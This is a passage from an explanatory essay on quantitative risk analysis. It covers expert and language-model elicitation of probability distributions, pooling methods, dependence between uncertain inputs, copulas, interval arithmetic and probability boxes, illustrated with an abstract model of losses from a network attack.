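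The early evidence for the method was weak. It beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 cases, but, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the comparison used the method's own formula and the same seed questions that had determined the weights. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. However, the comparison still used the method's own formula, and the gain came from narrower distributions, while accuracy was slightly lower than with equal weights.

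A simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) used a different measure of error on new questions. Performance weights reduced the error by 13% to 19% relative to equal weights. When the analyst also tuned the cut-off for the best score on the seed questions, there was little or no gain. Simple performance weights therefore seem worth using where good seed questions exist. For an unprecedented kind of attack, it is hard to know whether skill on the seed questions carries over.

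### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Analysts also have to decide how to combine the experts' distributions. A linear pool averages the experts' probabilities. A logarithmic pool multiplies their densities, each raised to the power of that expert's weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1.

Two experts might both use lognormal distributions for the number of attempts, with medians of 10 and 100. Each is 90% confident that the true number is within a factor of about 2.6 of their median. The linear pool has two humps and a 90% range of about 5 to 209. The logarithmic pool, with a weight of one half each, has a single hump around 32, which both experts think is unlikely, and a 90% range of about 12 to 82.

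Logarithmic pooling is attractive in theory because, unlike linear pooling, it gives the same result whether the experts update their distributions on new data before pooling or the analyst updates the pool afterwards. With a weight of one for each expert, it is also the exact answer if the experts' errors are independent and there is no other information. But experts who have read the same papers don't make independent errors, and the pool then treats their agreement as extra evidence. Linear pooling preserves the experts' disagreement, which a risk analyst usually needs to see.

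A third practice, averaging the experts' quantiles, is popular because it is easy. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts with 90% intervals of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. The average is 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either interval and outside both. In the 49 studies, Cooke found that the averaged quantiles failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 28, compared with two for the equally weighted linear pool. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in experts' point forecasts, or best guesses, have such fat tails that adding experts can make the average worse, whereas adding them to a pool of distributions improves its accuracy.

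### Language models as experts

Since panels are slow and expensive, researchers have begun to use language models to produce distributions. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 178 statistics from health, finance and employment data, such as the average weight of one group of patients. The models produced normal, beta or lognormal distributions, apparently to suit the type of quantity. Their estimates were about as good as estimates made from five data points, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

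Language models' intervals are worse than those of human experts. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked small models for order-of-magnitude estimates and found that their 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed the hit rate. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 400 questions about population statistics. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but more reasoning did not consistently help. Some of the shortfall may come from the wording, because a "95% confidence interval" around a survey percentage could be read as covering only the survey's sampling error.

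Both teams corrected the hit rates by widening the intervals based on the errors on a separate set of questions. That works if the new questions resemble the old ones, so it may not work for the frequency of a new kind of attack, which does not much resemble the share of Americans who have smoked.

For now, a language model is best treated as a single overconfident expert, however many times the analyst asks it, because its answers tend to share the same errors. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models how strongly various features affect an outcome, such as how a house's characteristics affect its price. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and models from two companies. The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than one answer, and a logarithmic pool that treated them as independent gave a narrower and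 narrower distribution around the same error. On 18 further problems with only 20 data points each, using the model's guesses as priors improved predictions on six and clearly worsened them on four, compared with the best conventional prior. Most of this evidence comes from one small model, and newer ones may do better.

### Tests an analyst can run

The easiest test is to change the distribution family and keep the ranges. Doing this for one factor at a time shows where the choice matters. In the network attack, switching n or d from log-uniform to uniform raises the mean loss by 41%, but switching any one of the probabilities raises it by only 21%. If switching all five factors changes the decision, the analyst can collect better information about the most influential ones or calculate from the ranges alone, without choosing a distribution. A similar test replaces the top 5% of the damage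 distribution with a heavier tail.

Analysts can also show experts what a fitted curve implies. An expert who gave 10, 30 and 100 may be surprised to learn that the PERT fit gives only a 4% chance of more than 70 attempts.

Analysts should widen intervals to correct for overconfidence, and the calibration studies suggest by how much. If 90% intervals contain the truth 60% of the time and the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals need to be about twice as wide. For a quantity that varies by ratios, the doubling applies on the logarithmic scale, so 10 to 100 attempts becomes roughly 3 to 316. For probabilities, making the same adjustment to the logarithm of the odds keeps the values between 0 and 1. The correction is crude because hit rates vary from panel to panel and from question to question.

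Suppose n and d are lognormal, with the ends of their ranges as the 5% and 95% quantiles, and the three probabilities stay log-uniform. The mean loss is $2.5 million. Doubling the widths for n and d alone raises the mean to $10.9 million but leaves the median at $1.12 million.

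## What changes when the inputs depend on one another?

Every simulation of the network attack so far has drawn the five factors independently. But attackers who are more skilled than expected would raise all three probabilities, and perhaps the damage as well. Allowing for this dependence can raise the mean loss more than fivefold without changing the median.

Risk analysts use the word "dependence" in two senses. Events depend on one another when the occurrence of one changes the probability of another. For example, an attacker who completes the first step is probably skilled, and so is more likely to complete the second. Uncertainties about parameters depend on one another when learning the true value of one parameter would change an analyst's estimate of another. The conditional probabilities in the network attack allow for dependence between events, but not between uncertainties.

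### Dependence between events

The chain rule gives the exact probability of completing every step of an attack if each step's probability is conditional on completing the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts consider each separately and estimate that 30% of all attackers could complete it. The product of these unconditional probabilities, 0.027, is the chance of completing all three steps only if the steps are independent. If the same 30% of attackers can complete every step, the chance is 0.3, about eleven times as high. If attackers who are good at one step are bad at another, it may be zero.

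The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that, for k events with known probabilities and unknown dependence,

max(0, p1 + ... + pk − (k − 1)) ≤ P(all k events happen) ≤ min(p1, ..., pk)

The upper bound holds because the events cannot all happen more often than the rarest of them does. For the lower bound, the chance that at least one event fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, which is k minus the sum of the p's. Subtracting this from 1 gives the lower bound. For three steps at 0.3, the bounds are 0 and 0.3. For three steps at 0.95, they are 0.85 and 0.95, and independence gives 0.857. Not knowing the dependence therefore matters far more for a chain of unlikely steps than for a chain of likely ones.

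Partial knowledge of how the steps depend on one another narrows the bounds on the probability that they all succeed. If success at one step never makes success at the others less likely, the lower bound rises to the product of the individual probabilities, which is the value under independence. For three steps that each have a 0.3 probability of success, the range becomes 0.027 to 0.3.

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) applies such bounds to a standard fault tree for a pressure tank. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if a certain relay fails, or if a pressure switch fails along with at least one of three other components. If these events are independent, the probability of a rupture is about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the pump runs. If they may depend on one another in any way, the probability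 is between 3 and 14 in 100,000.

Most of that increase comes from the pressure switch, which fails 1 time in 10,000. If failures are independent, the chance that the switch and another component fail together is less than 2 in 100 million. If a fire or a bad repair can disable both at once, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10,000.

Ferson and colleagues conclude that, by default, analysts should assume nothing about dependence instead of assuming independence. That is safer, but a range of 0 to 0.3 is of little use to the company in the example. The company would learn more by asking its experts for conditional probabilities, although these are harder to judge.

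### Dependence between parameters

Suppose the experts do give conditional probabilities, but nobody knows whether the attackers are amateurs or professionals, and the company thinks the two equally likely. Once the earlier steps have succeeded, each of the three steps has a 0.1 chance of success for amateurs and 0.5 for professionals. The mean for each step is 0.3, and the product of the three means is 0.027. But the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.001 for amateurs and 0.125 for professionals, and the average of these is 0.063. The product of the means is wrong because the chain rule holds within each case, so the probabilities have to be multiplied before they are averaged.

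An expert could allow for this in the conditional probabilities. Success at the first step is evidence that the attackers are professionals, which raises the chance of success at the second step from 0.30 to 0.43. Success at both raises the chance at the third to 0.48, and the product of 0.30, 0.43 and 0.48 is again about 0.063. But experts who give a range for each step's long-run success rate have not made this adjustment, so the analyst has to make it when combining the ranges.

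Nuclear engineers call this kind of link a state-of-knowledge correlation. Apostolakis and Kaplan described it in 1981, and the NRC's guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk assessments illustrates it with two identical valves, at least one of which must open. Analysts estimate the probability q that a valve fails from pooled data on similar valves. They don't know q exactly, but it is the same for both valves, so the probability that both fail is q².

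Let m be the mean of q and σ² its variance. By definition, σ² = E[(q − m)²], where E stands for the mean. Multiplying this out gives σ² = E[q²] − m², and so

E[q²] = m² + σ²

An analyst who draws a separate value of q for each valve gets a mean system failure probability of m², which omits the variance of q. In the NRC's example, m is 0.0015, so m² is about 2.3 in a million, while the true mean of q² is 6 in a million. Drawing the values separately understates the mean by a factor of 2.7 and the variance of the system's failure probability by a factor of about 50. The error grows with the uncertainty about q and with the number of identical components that must fail together.

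A simulation can account for this dependence by drawing one value of q in each run and using it for every component whose failure rate comes from the same data. The NRC warns analysts not to confuse this with the treatment of common cause failures, such as a fire that disables two pumps. Sharing q reflects the fact that analysts rely on the same pooled data for every pump of that type in the plant, so an error in their estimate affects all of those pumps. A reactor model needs to include both kinds of dependence.

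The link can also affect which accidents the model includes. Reactor models contain so many combinations of failures that programs discard those below some frequency, such as one in a billion per year. A program that calculates these frequencies as if the uncertainties were independent may discard combinations it should keep.

A related problem arises in simulations of rare structural failures. Subset simulation expresses the probability of failure as a product of conditional probabilities, each for reaching a more extreme level than the last. The chain rule justifies the product, but the simulation only estimates each probability, and the errors in those estimates may be related. An earlier version of the method treated the errors as independent. It badly underestimated the failure probability when the model's outputs were very uncertain, and its error ranges were sometimes too narrow and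 sometimes too wide.

Nikolov and Hristov (2026), in *Imprecise probabilistic subset simulation for rigorous bounding of the failure probability*, attribute the earlier version's error at least partly to its independence assumptions, and replace them with bounds that allow any dependence. Their ranges contained the reference value at most settings, including one where the earlier version's range did not. But at another setting, only 51 of 100 repeated runs produced a 95% range that contained it. Random variation in the sampling had a large effect on the result, and allowing for dependence does not remove this error.

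### The network attack with linked factors

In the network attack, each probability has a mean of 0.2485, and the product of the three means is about 0.015. If one unknown, such as the attackers' skill, sets all three probabilities to the same value p, the analyst needs the mean of p³ instead. For a log-uniform distribution, this is (0.5³ − 0.1³)/(3 × ln 5), or about 0.026, which raises the mean loss by two-thirds.

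If one unknown sets all five factors, a single random number u between 0 and 1 determines the loss. The loss in millions of dollars is L = 0.01 × 12,500^u, which ranges from $10,000 to $125 million. The table compares these cases with independence and with a case in which frequent attackers do little damage per attack, so d is at the bottom of its range when n is at the top.

| Dependence | Mean loss | 90% range |
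|---|---|---|
| n and d move in opposite directions | $1.5 million | $290,000 to $4.3 million |
| none | $2.35 million | $145,000 to $8.6 million |
| p1, p2 and p3 move together | $3.9 million | $72,000 to $17 million |
| all five move together | $13 million | $16,000 to $78 million |

The ranges and distributions of the individual factors are the same in every row, and the median loss is $1.12 million in each. A report giving only the median would therefore not show the effect of dependence at all. In the last row, the mean is nearly twelve times the median, and the loss has only a 24% chance of exceeding the mean.

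The last row is an extreme case, since no single unknown would exactly determine the number of attempts, the success of every step and the damage. It gives the highest mean that these five distributions allow, but not the highest 95% quantile, which could reach about $99 million if the factors' top values combined unfavorably. The realistic answer probably lies somewhere between independence and full dependence, and its position in that range matters to a company that could survive a $10 million loss but not an $80 million one.

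Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between the probabilities of different events, even though one unknown, such as how capable an AI system is, may affect several of them at once.

### Adding the shared cause to the model

The most informative way to represent dependence is to add its cause as a separate input, called a common parent. For the network attack, the program would first draw the attackers' skill, then draw the three probabilities from distributions that depend on that skill. Once the skill is fixed, the remaining uncertainties can be independent.

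One simple version uses random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In each run, the program draws one number S for skill and a separate number E for each step, and calculates

Z = √r × S + √(1 − r) × E

Each Z is also standard normal, and any two have correlation r. The program applies the normal CDF, Φ, to each Z and uses the result, a number between 0 and 1, as the random number u for that probability. Setting r to 0 makes the probabilities independent, and 1 makes them move together exactly. At r = 0.5, the mean loss is about $3.1 million, nearly halfway between $2.35 million and $3.9 million.

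A common parent gives critics a specific claim to dispute, such as whether skill at breaking in has much to do with skill at disabling systems. It also lets new evidence about one step change the estimates for the others. Some analysts therefore argue that every dependence should be explained this way.

Modelling the dependence between inputs can take more knowledge than anyone has. Ferson and colleagues describe a study of whether an exploding rocket booster at Cape Canaveral could start a wildfire in the Everglades. The mass and surface area of the fragments depend on each other, so the analyst would need a model of the explosion. Wind and humidity may also be related, and both fire risk and launches vary with the season, so the analyst would need a meteorologist too. Iskandar (2026) points out in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* that inputs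 may also share data sources or expert judgements, and no physical model will explain such a link.

### Rank correlation and reordering

An analyst who cannot model the cause can still specify how strongly two inputs move together. The usual measure, Pearson's correlation, shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) describes it as a natural measure for quantities with a joint normal distribution or one of similar shape. Pearson's correlation can mislead for skewed quantities, because a few huge values may dominate it. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the sorted list, so taking the logarithm of the damage does not change it.

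*A distribution-free approach to inducing rank correlation among input variables* (Iman and Conover, 1982) describes a way to introduce rank correlation into an existing sample. The method generates a reference table of random numbers, with one column per input and one row per run, whose columns have the desired correlations. It then rearranges each input's sampled values to match the order of the numbers in the corresponding column.

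We can apply the procedure to the five Latin hypercube runs from earlier, in which n and p1 have a rank correlation of −0.1. Suppose the reference numbers for n rise from the first run to the last, so the values of n keep their order.

| Run | n | Old p1 | Rank of reference number for p1 | New p1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.31 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 33 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.22 |
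| 4 | 48 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 89 | 0.22 | 4 | 0.31 |

The rank correlation is now 0.8. The program has used the same five values of p1, so p1's distribution is unchanged and every slice still appears exactly once, which makes the method convenient for Latin hypercube samples. Ferson and colleagues judged it probably the most widely used way to introduce correlation into Monte Carlo simulations.

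The sample may not match the requested correlation exactly. The documentation for *cornode*, an R function that carries out the method, advises users to check the result. Some sets of correlations are also impossible. If p1 has a correlation of 0.9 with both p2 and p3, for instance, the correlation between p2 and p3 must be at least 0.62. Five inputs form ten pairs, and experts who judge each pair separately can easily give correlations that contradict one another. Ferson and colleagues found that some commercial programs did not check for such contradictions.

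A more basic difficulty is that many different patterns of dependence can have the same rank correlation. The reordering copies the pattern in the reference table, and aggregate's *The Iman-Conover Method* notes that the shape of the joint distribution depends on the numbers used to build that table. If an analyst specifies only a correlation, the software determines the rest of the pattern.

### Copulas and joint extremes

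Copulas make the choice of pattern explicit. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution. According to a theorem that the mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959, any joint CDF F can be written as

F(x1, ..., xk) = C(F1(x1), ..., Fk(xk))

where F1 to Fk are the CDFs of the separate inputs and C is the copula. An analyst can therefore choose each input's distribution first and the dependence afterwards.

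For two inputs, the copula C(u, v) is the probability that the first is below its u quantile and the second is below its v quantile. If the inputs are independent, this is u × v. If they move together exactly, it is the smaller of u and v, and if they move in exactly opposite directions, it is max(0, u + v − 1). These last two values are Fréchet's bounds on the probability that both events occur, so every copula lies between them.

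The Gaussian copula is the pattern of dependence found in a joint normal distribution. The common parent formula with S and E produces one. Here is a draw for two of the probabilities with r = 0.5, starting from two independent standard normal numbers, 1.2 and −0.4:

| | Normal number Z | u = Φ(Z) | Probability, 0.1 × 5^u |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1.2 | 0.885 | 0.415 |
| p2 | 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.866 × (−0.4) = 0.254 | 0.600 | 0.263 |

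The factor 0.866 is √(1 − 0.5²). If the expert gives a rank correlation ρ, the analyst first converts it with r = 2 × sin(πρ/6), which changes 0.8 to 0.81.

The Gaussian copula is easy to use, but the dependence between inputs weakens at the extremes. With r = 0.5, if one input is in its top 5%, the other has a 24% chance of being in its own top 5%. For the top 1%, the chance is 13%, and for the top 0.1% it is 5%. For any r below 1, the chance approaches zero as the cutoff becomes more extreme, and statisticians call this limit the tail dependence.

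Real extremes often have a common cause. A new hacking tool might push the number of attempts, the success rates and the damage to the top of their ranges together. A Student t copula can represent such a shock because it multiplies all the normally distributed numbers in a run by the same random amount, which is occasionally very large. With r = 0.5 and three degrees of freedom, a setting that makes large shocks fairly common, the chance that the second input is extreme when the first one is levels off at about 31% as the threshold for "extreme" rises. If the true dependence is like this, a Gaussian copula with the right overall correlation will greatly understate the chance of joint disasters.

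Analysts rarely have enough data to tell which copula is right, because joint extremes hardly ever occur. They can run the model with both copulas, and if the decision depends on the choice, the correlation alone is not enough to support it.

Two quantities can have zero correlation and still depend on each other. If pipes burst in both severe cold and severe heat, the correlation between temperature and bursts may be zero, even though temperature largely determines how many pipes burst. Ferson and colleagues consider two quantities, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. If the two are independent, their sum has a 12.5% chance of being below 14. If we know only that they are uncorrelated, that chance can be anywhere from zero to about 40%.

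### When dependence narrows a result

Positive dependence widens the range of a sum or a product of positive factors, because high values coincide with high values and low with low. In a difference or a ratio, it has the opposite effect, because the errors partly cancel. For two quantities X and Y,

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

where Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If the standard deviations are 2 and 1 and the correlation is 0.5, the covariance is 1. The sum then has a variance of 7 and the difference a variance of 3, while under independence both would have a variance of 5.

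This matters whenever an analyst compares two options. Suppose the company considers a safeguard that halves p3 and changes nothing else. The expected loss with the safeguard is half the expected loss without it, whatever the true values of the five factors. But if the analyst draws the five factors separately for each option, the ratio of the two losses has a 90% range of about 0.03 to 9, and the safeguard appears to have a 35% chance of increasing the loss. Using the same draws for both options gives a ratio of exactly one half in every run.

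## What can be computed from ranges alone?

Interval arithmetic uses the lower and upper limits of each input to calculate lower and upper limits for the result. Unlike a simulation, it doesn't require a distribution for each input or a description of how the inputs depend on each other.

Some information comes only as a range. If a pump worked at the March inspection and had failed by the June one, it failed at some time in between. If a laboratory test does not detect a chemical, the concentration is somewhere between zero and the test's detection limit.

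### The rules and the guarantee

Kearfott, in *Interval Computations*, finds early forms of the method in work from 1924 and 1931, and dates its modern development from the dissertation of the mathematician Ramon Moore, who published the book *Interval Analysis* in 1966. Moore wanted computers to keep track of their own rounding errors. There is one rule for each operation of arithmetic:

| Operation | Rule | Example |
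|---|---|---|
| Addition | [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] | [3, 6] + [1, 3] = [4, 9] |
| Subtraction | [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c] | [3, 6] − [1, 3] = [0, 5] |
| Multiplication | [a, b] × [c, d] = from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd | [3, 6] × [1, 3] = [3, 18] |
| Division | [a, b] ÷ [c, d] = [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], if [c, d] does not contain zero | [3, 6] ÷ [1, 3] = [1, 6] |

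Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, derives these rules from facts about inequalities. For ranges [a, b] and [c, d], the smallest possible difference is a − d. Multiplication requires comparing all four products of the endpoints, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. If both ranges are positive, the product runs from ac to bd.

A program can evaluate a long formula by applying the rules one step at a time. If every input lies in its range, the result lies in the output range. This holds whatever the inputs' distributions and however the inputs depend on each other, because each rule covers every combination of values. The program rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so rounding cannot leave the true result outside the computed range.

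### The network attack from its ranges

All five factors are positive, so the lowest loss is 10 × 0.1³ × $1 million, or $10,000, and the highest is 100 × 0.5³ × $10 million, or $125 million. The upper limit is 12,500 times the lower one. With independent log-uniform factors, the 90% range was $145,000 to $8.6 million, a factor of about 60.

The 90% range leaves out a tenth of the results, but that explains little of the gap. Most of it comes from independence and from the shapes of the distributions, neither of which was in the ranges. The chance that L exceeds $62.5 million, half the upper limit, shows how much each assumption contributes:

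| What the analyst assumes | Chance that L exceeds $62.5 million |
|---|---|
| log-uniform factors, independent | about 1 in 17,000 |
| log-uniform factors, all moving together | 7% |
| uniform factors, all moving together | 15% |
| the ranges alone | anything from 0 to 100% |

Independence matters most here, because a loss near the top needs all five factors to be high at once. The last row is so wide because the ranges allow all the factors to be at their upper limits together, or all at their lower limits.

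### What people take a range to mean

In the 1990s the risk analyst Scott Ferson asked a mailing list for risk analysts what can be said about A × B when A is between 0.2 and 0.4, B is between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about either. *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) reports that about two-thirds of the 55 people who replied gave the interval product, 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third proposed a probabilistic method, and most of those would have drawn A and B from uniform distributions. Two people suggested a uniform distribution for the product itself.

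These answers have only their limits in common. The chance that the product exceeds 0.18 is 2.6% if A and B have independent uniform distributions, and 14% if the product itself has a uniform distribution. If only the interval is given, the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, since A might really be 0.4 and B 0.5.

People who answer with the interval treat a range as a pair of limits. The quantity could be fixed anywhere between them or vary in any pattern. People who use a uniform distribution treat the range as a description of someone's beliefs, in which every value is equally likely. Ferson objects that the probabilistic answer makes central values of the product more likely than extreme ones, and that nothing in the problem justifies this.

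Ferson's objection assumes that probabilities are frequencies in the world. Ferson acknowledges that most probability theorists instead treat them as degrees of belief, and on that view 2.6% is a good answer if it reflects what the analyst believes. Ferson also allows that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number, and each factor in the network attack is such a number. But Ferson sees no place in public health decisions for an analyst's beliefs, as distinct from the evidence.

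I would not settle this by choosing a philosophy of probability.

Whether ranges are enough depends on what the answer is for. Kreinovich and colleagues describe a building whose rooms each have a maximum permitted load. A design that withstands random loads could still collapse under a rare but permitted combination, so the engineer needs to know the worst case, not its probability. An insurer setting a premium needs an average, which can't be calculated from the limits alone.

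### When an input appears twice

If X is between 1 and 2, X − X is zero, but the subtraction rule for ranges gives −1 to 1 because it treats the two Xs as unrelated numbers with the same range. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021), which describes software for such calculations, notes that repeated variables seem to cause trouble in most, if not all, methods of calculating with uncertainty.

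Subtracting ranges to find the saving from the safeguard that halves p3 causes the same problem as separate draws did, because it treats the losses with and without the safeguard as unrelated. Subtracting the range with the safeguard, $5,000 to $62.5 million, from the range without it puts the saving between −$62.5 million and $125 million. The true saving is half of L, so this range contains it but is three times too wide.

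Rewriting the formula so that each input appears only once removes the problem. Walster explains in *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals* that Moore proved the computed range is then exact, provided the formula uses only ordinary arithmetic and never divides by zero. The formula for L already has this form, so $10,000 and $125 million are the tightest limits the input ranges allow.

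Fault-tree formulas often need rewriting before interval arithmetic can give exact ranges. Suppose attackers have two independent ways in, with success probabilities p and q, each between 0.1 and 0.5. The chance that at least one works is p + q − pq. Applying interval arithmetic to this formula gives −0.05 to 0.99, which includes negative probabilities. The equivalent formula 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) uses each input only once, so it gives the exact range, 0.19 to 0.75.

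When the rules for calculating with ranges give limits that are too wide, the analyst can divide the ranges into pieces. Kearfott's example is x(x − 1) for x between 0 and 1. The rules give −1 to 0, but the true range is −0.25 to 0. Applying them to each half of the range and combining the results gives −0.5 to 0. Four pieces give −0.375 to 0, and a hundred give −0.255 to 0. Moore showed that subdivision can bring the limits as close to the true ones as the analyst likes, and *(Extended) Interval Analysis* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) provides a computer-checked proof of convergence for functions whose slope is limited. However, the number of calculations grows quickly with the number of inputs, and a hundred pieces for each of five inputs makes ten billion combinations.

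An optimisation program reduces that work by searching directly for the lowest and highest outputs. Interval arithmetic can help it rule out regions of inputs. If the program has already found an output of 3, and interval arithmetic shows that every output from a region exceeds 5, the program can discard that region from its search for the minimum. Ordinary optimisers are often faster, but they may stop at a low point that is not the lowest, which makes the reported range too narrow.

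Some wide ranges are correct, however. Moore calculates a sequence in which the nth number is 1 minus n times the one before. When the starting value is known only to lie between 0.63 and 0.64, the seventh step gives a range of −39.6 to 10.8, although the true value is about 0.112. The range is this wide because the seven steps multiply the initial uncertainty by 5,040. Repetition does not add to it, since each step uses the previous value only once. Rewriting the steps therefore cannot narrow the range without better information about the starting value.

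### When the endpoints are enough

A model is monotone if raising any one input always moves the output in the same direction. Two runs then give the exact output range, one with each input at the end of its range that lowers the output and one with each at the opposite end. This works even if an input appears more than once in the formula, with no need to rewrite it. For example, p + q − pq rises with both probabilities, so if each lies between 0.1 and 0.5, setting both to 0.1 and then both to 0.5 gives the output range, 0.19 to 0.75.

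*How hard can it be?* (2024) uses this property for attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways an attacker can combine steps to reach a goal. The attacker's highest chance of success never falls when the probability of a step rises. An analyst who has only ranges for the step probabilities can therefore find the range of that chance by calculating it once with all the lower limits and once with all the upper limits.

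If it is not known whether the output rises or falls as each input increases, Kreinovich and colleagues suggest running the model once with best guesses, once more for each input with only that input changed, and twice at the extremes. A model with 1,000 inputs needs 1,003 runs. These tests cannot prove that a model is monotone, since an output that rises near the best guess may fall elsewhere.

The same team offers a shortcut for models that are close to a weighted sum of their inputs when the input ranges are narrow. It draws errors from heavy-tailed Cauchy distributions, whose widths add in the same way as interval widths. About 200 runs estimate the output's width to within 20%, with 95% confidence, however many inputs there are. The ranges in the network attack are far too wide for this method.

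Checking only the endpoints of the input ranges can miss the output's true minimum or maximum if the output changes direction between them. *Representation and Problem Solving with Distribution Envelope Determination (DEnv)* (Berleant and Zhang, 2004) gives the example y = (a + b)^a, with a between 0.1 and 1 and b between 0 and 1. The four combinations of endpoints give values from 0.79 to 2, but the true minimum is 0.69, at a = 0.37 and b = 0.

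Checking only the endpoints of a range can hide a risk. Suppose an attacker makes between 10 and 100 attempts, and frequent attackers are easier to notice, so that n × e^(−n/30) of n attempts escape notice. This gives 7.2 for 10 attempts and 3.6 for 100, but 11 for 30, so the endpoints understate the maximum by about a third. Interval arithmetic gives too wide a range, about 0.4 to 72, because it treats the two occurrences of n in the formula as independent.

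*Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that finding tight limits on the output of a slow, non-monotone model takes a lot of computation, because it requires trying many combinations of inputs. Engineers therefore often search a surrogate, which is a fast approximation of the model. The resulting limits apply to the surrogate, and they apply to the model only if the engineer can also bound the approximation error.

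### Where the guarantee stops

The range for L does not show whether a loss of $100 million is likely or nearly impossible. Analysts who know something about the likelihoods can add that information by using probability boxes. Analysts disagree about how useful such a wide range is without it.

The output also depends directly on every endpoint. Doubling the maximum damage to $20 million doubles the upper limit to $250 million, but raised the mean in the independent simulation by only about 60%. If all five upper limits are 20% too high, the upper limit of the output is about 2.5 times its correct value. If one expert gives zero as the lower limit for p2, the lowest loss is zero, whatever the other experts say.

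Interval arithmetic also includes combinations of values that the analyst may know to be impossible. If attackers who try ten times as often always do a tenth of the damage, n × d stays at $100 million, and L lies between $100,000 and $12.5 million. To get this narrower range, the analyst has to write the link between n and d into the formula.

The guarantee covers the calculation but not the formula. Moore recalls a physicist who blamed rounding errors for some puzzling results. Interval arithmetic showed that those errors were no larger than one in the sixth decimal place, and the real fault was an inadequate mathematical description of the process.

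Experts' ranges are seldom true bounds, and this is the most serious limit of interval arithmetic in risk models. If the five ranges are 90% intervals, each has a 10% chance of missing the true value, and the analyst can be sure only that all five are right at least half the time. The output range may still contain the true loss much more often than that. If the factors are independent and lognormal, it does so more than 99.9% of the time, but interval arithmetic was meant to avoid such assumptions.

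Overconfidence makes this worse. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), the 75% intervals of 93 experts contained an average of 1.8 out of four outcomes, while calibrated intervals would have contained about three. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning with data, GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true effect 46% of the time.

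Widening the input ranges has a large effect on the result when extreme input values don't average out. If the ranges for n and d are doubled on the logarithmic scale and the three probabilities are left unchanged, L ranges from $1,000 to $1.25 billion.

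## How do probability boxes combine ranges with distributions?

Suppose the company has tested its own defences for years and trusts the log-uniform distributions for the three step probabilities, but has only ranges for the number of attempts and the damage. A Monte Carlo simulation would require the analyst to invent distributions for n and d, while interval arithmetic would ignore the distributions for p1, p2 and p3. A probability box, or p-box, lets the analyst use both kinds of information in one calculation.

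A p-box is a pair of CDFs, a lower one and an upper one, that the analyst takes to enclose the true CDF. It can be used to bound the probability that a quantity is at or below a given value, or to bound the value at a given probability. *Rough but ready tools for calculations under variability and uncertainty* (Ferson, 2007) gives an example of both. The chance that the quantity is 15 or less is between 0 and 25%, and the 95% quantile is between 40 and 70. The 40 comes from the upper CDF, which reaches 95% at a smaller value than the lower CDF does.

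If the analyst knows the distribution exactly, the upper and lower CDFs coincide. If the analyst knows only a range, the upper CDF jumps from 0 to 1 at the bottom of the range and the lower CDF does so at the top. Probability bounds analysis, or calculating with p-boxes, therefore agrees with ordinary probability theory in the first case and with interval arithmetic in the second. Ferson argues that probability theory by itself leads analysts to say more than they know, which he calls lying, and that interval analysis leads them to say less than they know, which he calls cowardice.

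### Building a p-box from a few numbers

Iskandar (2020), in *Probability bound analysis*, gives formulas for building p-boxes from the summary figures analysts usually have. For example, if n lies between 10 and 100 and has a median of 30, the upper bound on its CDF is 0.5 from 10 to 30 and 1 after that. The lower bound is 0 up to 30, 0.5 from 30 to 100, and 1 at 100.

If the analyst knows the mean μ instead of the median, and the limits are a and b, the bounds are curved:

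lower CDF = (x − μ)/(x − a) for x between μ and b

upper CDF = (b − μ)/(b − x) for x between a and μ

The lower CDF is 0 below the mean, and the upper CDF is 1 above it. To derive the first formula for a mean of 40, let q be the chance that n exceeds 70. All other values are at least 10, so the mean is at least 70q + 10(1 − q), and q can't be more than 0.5. Adding a standard deviation tightens the bounds further.

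| What the analyst knows about n | Highest chance that n exceeds 70 | Highest chance that n exceeds 90 |
|---|---|---|
| limits of 10 and 100 | 100% | 100% |
| limits and a median of 30 | 50% | 50% |
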